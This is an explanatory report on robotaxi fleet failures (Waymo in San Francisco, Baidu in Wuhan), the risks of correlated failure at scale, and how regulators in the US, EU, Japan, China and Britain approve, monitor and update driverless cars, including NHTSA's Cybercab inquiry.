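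A fleet can cope for hours and then jam when its cars request help faster than staff can answer. Suppose 800 cars each meet 12 dark signals an hour and ask for help at one in ten. That makes 960 requests an hour, but ten assistants who take a minute per request can answer only 600. The queue grows until 300 cars are stopped, because the 500 still moving then send only 600 requests an hour. Each stopped car waits half an hour. With half as many cars, there would be 480 requests an hour, and the same ten assistants could keep up.

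The real jam was probably harder to clear because stopped robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, as a post from Stanford CIS observed. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to notify its cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. Both should help in the next power cut. Koopman wants regulators to require proof that the cars could also handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

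A larger share of a fleet can fail without any power cut. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" that affected at least 100 cars, Reuters reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Wang writes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that nobody reported injuries, though online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the taxis.

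An unofficial account attributes the failure to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a fallback that made each car stop where it was. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours because neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought help, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site. If this account is right, the fallback failed in the opposite way to Cruise's, because the Baidu taxis should have moved out of traffic, while the Cruise taxi should have stayed still.

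China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles, so companies could not add cars or enter new cities (The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). It allowed permits again by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A draft national standard completed in June would require cars to handle a lost connection by themselves.

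### From 100 cars to 100,000

Suppose a fault puts a car in danger once every 10 million miles. A fleet of 100 taxis, each driving 52,000 miles a year, would encounter it about once every two years, and its engineers might never hear of it. A fleet of 100,000 would encounter it ten times a week. The rate per mile is the same in both fleets, but the larger one could hurt hundreds of people before anyone installed a fix.

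Averages also hide whether cars fail at the same time. Suppose each car is stuck for ten minutes a week on average. That average is the same whether the cars get stuck at random times or all together, but in the second case far more cars are stuck at the worst moment.

| | 100 cars | 100,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at a typical moment, if the cars fail independently | 0.1 | 100 |
| Stuck at once, if they share the failure | 100 | 100,000 |
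| Needing someone to fetch them after a shared failure | 8 | 7,600 |

The last row is based on San Francisco, where staff had to retrieve cars from a fleet of 829 at least 63 times. A hundred stopped cars could disrupt one city for an evening. A fleet of a hundred thousand would be spread over many cities, so a local power cut could not stop every car, but a faulty software release or a failed data centre might. Developers limit the danger from faulty releases by introducing software in stages, though a fault that appears only in rare conditions can pass every stage.

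Waymo's recalls already show that a shared fault affects more cars as its fleet grows. The gate recall covered 1,212 vehicles. A recall in June 2026 covered 3,871, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo's cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A month earlier, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) had reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

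A cyberattack would be a deliberate correlated failure. An intruder who gained control of the system that sends updates or commands to the cars could affect the whole fleet at once, at the worst possible time. A clean crash record is almost no evidence against this risk, because attackers don't strike at random. It helps to limit what any one system can order the cars to do, and to make sure that each car can stop safely without the network.

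### How much one case should count

Fox Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update* reports that Waymo answered criticism of the gate recall by citing its record of reducing injuries over tens of millions of miles. This is a good argument against judging the cars by their most memorable failures. Investigators find a flaw in nearly every crash they study, and nobody investigates crashes that were avoided. A comparison with human drivers also has to include the one who struck the pedestrian in San Francisco and fled.

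Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected over 271 million miles. At that rate, 100,000 taxis would avoid about 1,050 such crashes a year. If nearly half of their miles were empty and replaced nobody's driving, they would avoid about half as many. Shared failures would have to seriously injure hundreds of people every year to cancel out this benefit, and neither San Francisco's power cut nor Wuhan's outage came close to that.

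The crash record can't establish how likely a fleet-wide disaster is. When crashes are independent, each mile adds evidence, so a large fleet gathers it quickly. For a failure that hits all the cars together, evidence accumulates with each year or each triggering event, such as an earthquake, regardless of fleet size. Waymo has operated without safety drivers for about six years. If none of those years brought a fleet-wide disaster, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of one every two years. Doubling the fleet would double the number of cars in such a disaster without tightening that bound.

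Drills can supply some of the missing evidence. San Francisco has asked California's regulators to make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and rehearse them with the city. A rehearsal with the phone network switched off would test in one afternoon how a fleet operates during an outage, which millions of ordinary miles might never do.

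## What regulators require before and after deployment

San Francisco can request emergency drills, but only an agency that controls permits can require them. How much these agencies can demand, and when, varies by country. American federal law lets the manufacturer decide that a car is fit for sale and the government checks afterwards, whereas European and Japanese authorities decide before the sale. Some places also license the company that runs a driverless service, much as they license bus operators.

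| Place | Before the car goes on sale | Before a driverless taxi service opens |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law | The manufacturer certifies the car itself | No federal permit |
| California | Same as above | Permits from two state agencies |
| European Union | A national authority approves the type of car | Permission from the country concerned |
| Japan | The transport ministry approves the system | A permit from the local public safety commission |
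| China | The industry ministry approves the model | City permits |
| Britain, from the second half of 2027 | Type approval, then authorisation as self-driving | An operator's licence |

### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify that their cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover such things as brakes, lamps and mirrors. NHTSA investigates when a certified car appears not to comply. If the car does not meet a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it.

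None of these standards tests how well an automated driving system drives. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, a survey by the law firm Covington (2026), quotes NHTSA as saying that its brake standard doesn't address "whether [a] vehicle's brakes are actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario." A car with good brakes meets that standard even if its software never applies them for a pedestrian.

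The standards obstruct unusual interiors because they were written for cars with human drivers. Waymo avoids the problem by fitting its equipment to cars that keep their steering wheels and pedals. A manufacturer that leaves out the controls can apply for a commercial exemption under Part 555 of the federal regulations. NHTSA can grant the exemption on any of four grounds, but it generally has to find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the car is at least as safe as one that complies. It can exempt up to 2,500 of a manufacturer's vehicles a year.

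Amazon's Zoox certified in July 2022 that its taxi, which has no steering wheel, met federal safety standards, and NHTSA began investigating the following March, according to Gear Live (2026). In August 2025 NHTSA let Zoox demonstrate the taxi but not charge for rides. Zoox had to remove or cover every claim that its vehicles fully met the standards, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala*. The same month, Zoox applied for a two-year commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, as PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules* (2026) describes. NHTSA granted the exemption in July 2026, four years after Zoox certified the taxi.

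### The Cybercab inquiry

Tesla certified that the Cybercab met every applicable standard instead of applying for an exemption, and began charging for rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to its opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency would examine the process and data behind the certification, and how far Tesla had relied on treating some standards as "inapplicable".

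A week later NHTSA issued a Special Order with 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. In *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, Lambert (2026) expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car without a human driver.

The brake standard is the hardest for Tesla to argue against. It requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control," as quoted in Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026), and the Cybercab has no pedals. In June NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for vehicles that humans will never drive, which suggests that it currently applies to them. Tesla could reply that agencies sometimes amend a rule just to remove doubt, but NHTSA has said that existing standards remain in force until it finishes the changes.

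NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car and then removed them. Federal law forbids manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment, so removing the controls could be a second violation.

The maximum penalty of $139 million, which news reports emphasized, is for failing to answer NHTSA's requests properly, not for selling the car. Centrum.cz gives the rate as $27,874 per violation per day. At that rate, the penalty would take almost 14 years to reach the maximum for a single violation, or about eight months if NHTSA counted each of the 21 requests separately.

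NHTSA moved the deadline for Tesla's answers from 30 September to 30 October, the date given in EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). Tesla answered on time and asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential. The only substantial public document is a 30-page guide for emergency crews, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. NHTSA's chief counsel can still order Tesla to release a public version. Some of the material may contain trade secrets, but Tesla's reading of a published brake standard seems unlikely to be one.

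NHTSA has not found that the Cybercab breaks any standard. If it finds a violation, Tesla would have to recall the cars or persuade the agency that the violation doesn't matter for safety. Adding a brake pedal would require changing the hardware, not just updating the software. Neither outcome would show whether the Cybercab drives well, because the inquiry is about whether the vehicle meets the standards.

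The dispute may also become moot, because NHTSA has proposed or announced changes to most of the standards that assume a driver, and says these may make individual exemptions unnecessary. The agency proposed new lighting rules on 23 October, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). The brake change is unlikely before 2028, according to Primary Ignition, although NHTSA talks of finishing in the coming months.

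### Plans for a federal driving test

NHTSA has begun work on a rule about how automated vehicles drive. The federal rulemaking agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, lists a plan to identify skills that an automated driving system must have and to assess them with "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. The work was due to start with a request for comments in October 2026. A formal proposal and a final rule would still have to follow. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

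Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a car passes. That is fair to companies, but they can tune their software to pass a test that predictable. Like the Michigan group's test of 14 skills, it also wouldn't give a crash rate.

Congress has considered requiring a safety case instead. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would make NHTSA write a rule requiring every manufacturer to keep one that covers driving performance, emergency vehicles, school buses, local traffic laws and cybersecurity, according to a staff memo for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup* (2026). The law firm Sidley, in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, says the resulting standard would be very different from any before it. This is true because manufacturers would have to argue that their vehicles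 are safe, rather than meet a measured limit such as a stopping distance.

The subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted no. The dispute was largely over limits on state and local powers and how much data companies must report. Testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026, not the roboticist) expressed "grave concerns" about expanding federal authority.

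H.R. 7390 is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, and will lapse if it isn't law when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Dingell has said she still expects a bipartisan law, so a safety case requirement could return with weaker limits on the states.

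No federal rule currently requires a safety case. In June, NHTSA withdrew a voluntary scheme for automated vehicles after companies indicated that few would join and safety groups objected that it was voluntary. The Transportation Department's September strategy also creates no new duties and relies on investigations, recalls and crash reports, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*.

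### California's permits

States decide who may drive on their roads, and California uses that power to require permits for self-driving vehicles. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs a permit from the Public Utilities Commission.

To deploy its cars, the company must describe the conditions in which they can drive, explain how it tested them, certify that they are safe and show that it can pay $5 million in damages. The state does not run its own driving test, so this approval too depends heavily on what the company reports.

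A permit has an advantage over a recall because it lets officials restrict a service before anyone has diagnosed the fault. After Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones, the federal remedy was a recall in June to correct the software. Cars kept entering such zones, and in November California withdrew Waymo's permission to use freeways.

### Approval before sale

A European carmaker needs type approval, for which a national authority examines a representative vehicle and its documents before the model goes on sale. Approval in one EU country is valid in all of them. Centrum.cz points out that an American certificate would not qualify a Cybercab for Czech roads.

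UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. The EU adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 for cars that need no driver. Under that regulation, the approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, checks its simulations, and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must keep monitoring the cars and report serious incidents.

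The European regulation also includes an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, while American law sets no such number. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, less than a third of the American human rate used by Kalra and Paddock. A fleet would need to drive about 900 million miles without a death to support a claim that it meets the target, if driving were the only evidence. No manufacturer could do that before its first sale, so approval has to rest on audits, simulation and limited tests. The regulation also lets manufacturers propose a different measure.

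The 2022 rules limited each type of car to 1,500 vehicles a year. A company with one type would have needed almost three years to match Waymo's current fleet of about 4,000. The European Commission announced in March 2025 that it would widen the rules.

Japan regulates the car and the service separately. The transport ministry approves the driving system and its operating conditions. Since April 2023, anyone running a level 4 service has also had to get a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and appoint someone to supervise the cars.

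China admits level 3 and level 4 models through a pilot that began in November 2023. A manufacturer applies together with the company that will use the cars, and the cars may run only on designated roads. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two level 3 models, one limited to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other to 80 km/h in Beijing. Robotaxis depend on city permits, but the central government can quickly stop new permits, as it did after Baidu's outage in Wuhan.

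A United Nations text may make these systems more alike. The UN forum for vehicle rules approved a global technical regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, with the support of the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and Britain, Covington reports. The forum's preparatory guidelines combined an audit of the manufacturer's safety argument with track tests, road tests and monitoring in use. However, a global technical regulation doesn't become law in any country by itself. NHTSA would have to write its own rule, and Covington doubts that it would keep all the substance of the UN text.

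### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the most explicit standard for how safe the cars must be. Ministers must write safety principles intended to ensure that the cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that British roads are safer with them than without them.

The British test is stricter than requiring a car to be safer than the average driver. A car 10% safer than the average driver would meet the threshold for early release in RAND's study, but it could still be far deadlier than a sober, attentive driver and fail the British test. The Act contains no figure, and nobody has a reliable crash rate for careful drivers, so regulators will have to rely partly on models such as Waymo's, despite their weaknesses.

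The Act also requires each authorised car to have a company behind it that answers for how it drives and keeps it meeting the test. If the car doesn't need anyone on board who could take over, a licensed operator must oversee each journey. Giving the government false or misleading safety information can be a crime. In 2025 the government announced that it would allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026. It plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

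### When the software changes

A manufacturer can replace a car's driving software after the car is approved for sale, so regulators also need to oversee updates. Under UN Regulation 156, which the EU and Japan apply, the authority first approves the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must record which software is in which car, test each update, and check whether it affects anything that the authority approved.

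A manufacturer can install a software update without returning to the approval authority if the update neither changes approved characteristics nor makes the approval documents inaccurate. Otherwise, the manufacturer needs an extension of the approval or a new one. An identification number links the approved functions to their software, and it must change when the approval does.

The manufacturer is the first to judge what an update affects, and it can be wrong. An engineer completing the Regulation 156 forms in good faith could easily have missed the connection between Waymo's August 2025 release and school buses.

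Japan has required permission for certain changes to automated driving software since 2020. China's industry ministry told carmakers in 2021 guidance not to add or update automated driving functions through software without approval. In the United States, manufacturers don't need federal approval for an update. Waymo, for example, installed its hotfix in November 2025 and filed the recall in December.

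If that fix had needed a two-month review, the delay would have led to roughly 12 more citations for illegal passes, at the fleet's mileage and citation rate that autumn. But the same review of the August release might have prevented all of them, if the reviewers had thought to test the car around school buses. A sensible rule would let urgent corrections through quickly and reserve the slow review for changes in what the car can do.

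None of these systems offers a way to approve a car that rewrites its own driving software while in use. The procedures under Regulation 156 depend on knowing the software version before it is installed, which is impossible if the car keeps changing its software. A manufacturer might get approval for small adjustments within tested limits, such as a correction for tyre wear. American federal standards don't cover driving software, so they don't forbid software that alters itself, but NHTSA could order a recall if such software proved dangerous.

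### Who pays when nobody drives

Britain settled compensation first, in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Under this law, the girl hit in Santa Monica would have had to show that the car caused her injury, but not that 17 mph was too fast or that the software was defective. The insurer can limit or refuse payment to an owner who failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety. The 2024 Act adds that a person in the driver's seat is not guilty of driving offences that result from the car driving itself.

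In America, crash victims mostly rely on state law, which requires them to prove negligence or a defective product. Federal law states that meeting a safety standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability. Traffic law has been slower to adapt. Police had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke the rules, but since July 2026 California officers have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of violation.

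The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and keeps manufacturers liable for defects caused by later updates under their control. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. European liability law therefore already covers damage that a self-teaching car might cause, even though European approval rules don't clearly provide for such a car.

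Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it is least effective for the worst failures. A large company can pay for one injury, while a start-up that sends a bad update to its 500 cars might go bankrupt before it pays the victims. Insurance requirements therefore matter more than the size of the fines.

### Early permission or proof in advance

Supporters of the American approach argue that officials can't foresee most faults and that the best evidence comes from real driving. The figures for deaths support this argument, since no company can drive 275 million miles before it starts operating commercially. Opponents reply that a recall comes after somebody has found the fault, sometimes because a car has hit someone. Monitoring also depends on data, and federal rules still don't require companies to report their mileage.

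The exemption limit that Tesla avoided, 2,500 vehicles a year, offers a reasonable compromise. If 2,500 taxis each drove 52,000 miles a year, they would take about 15 months to cover the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculate for showing a 20% reduction in injuries. NHTSA can also attach reporting conditions to an exemption, which it can't do when a manufacturer certifies its own cars. Self-certification has no vehicle limit either, so Tesla can add Cybercabs as fast as it can build them while NHTSA reads its answers. The exemption limit is currently the same however safely the vehicles drive. Raising it for companies with good injury records would reward safe driving and still restrict the number of vehicles running a bad system.
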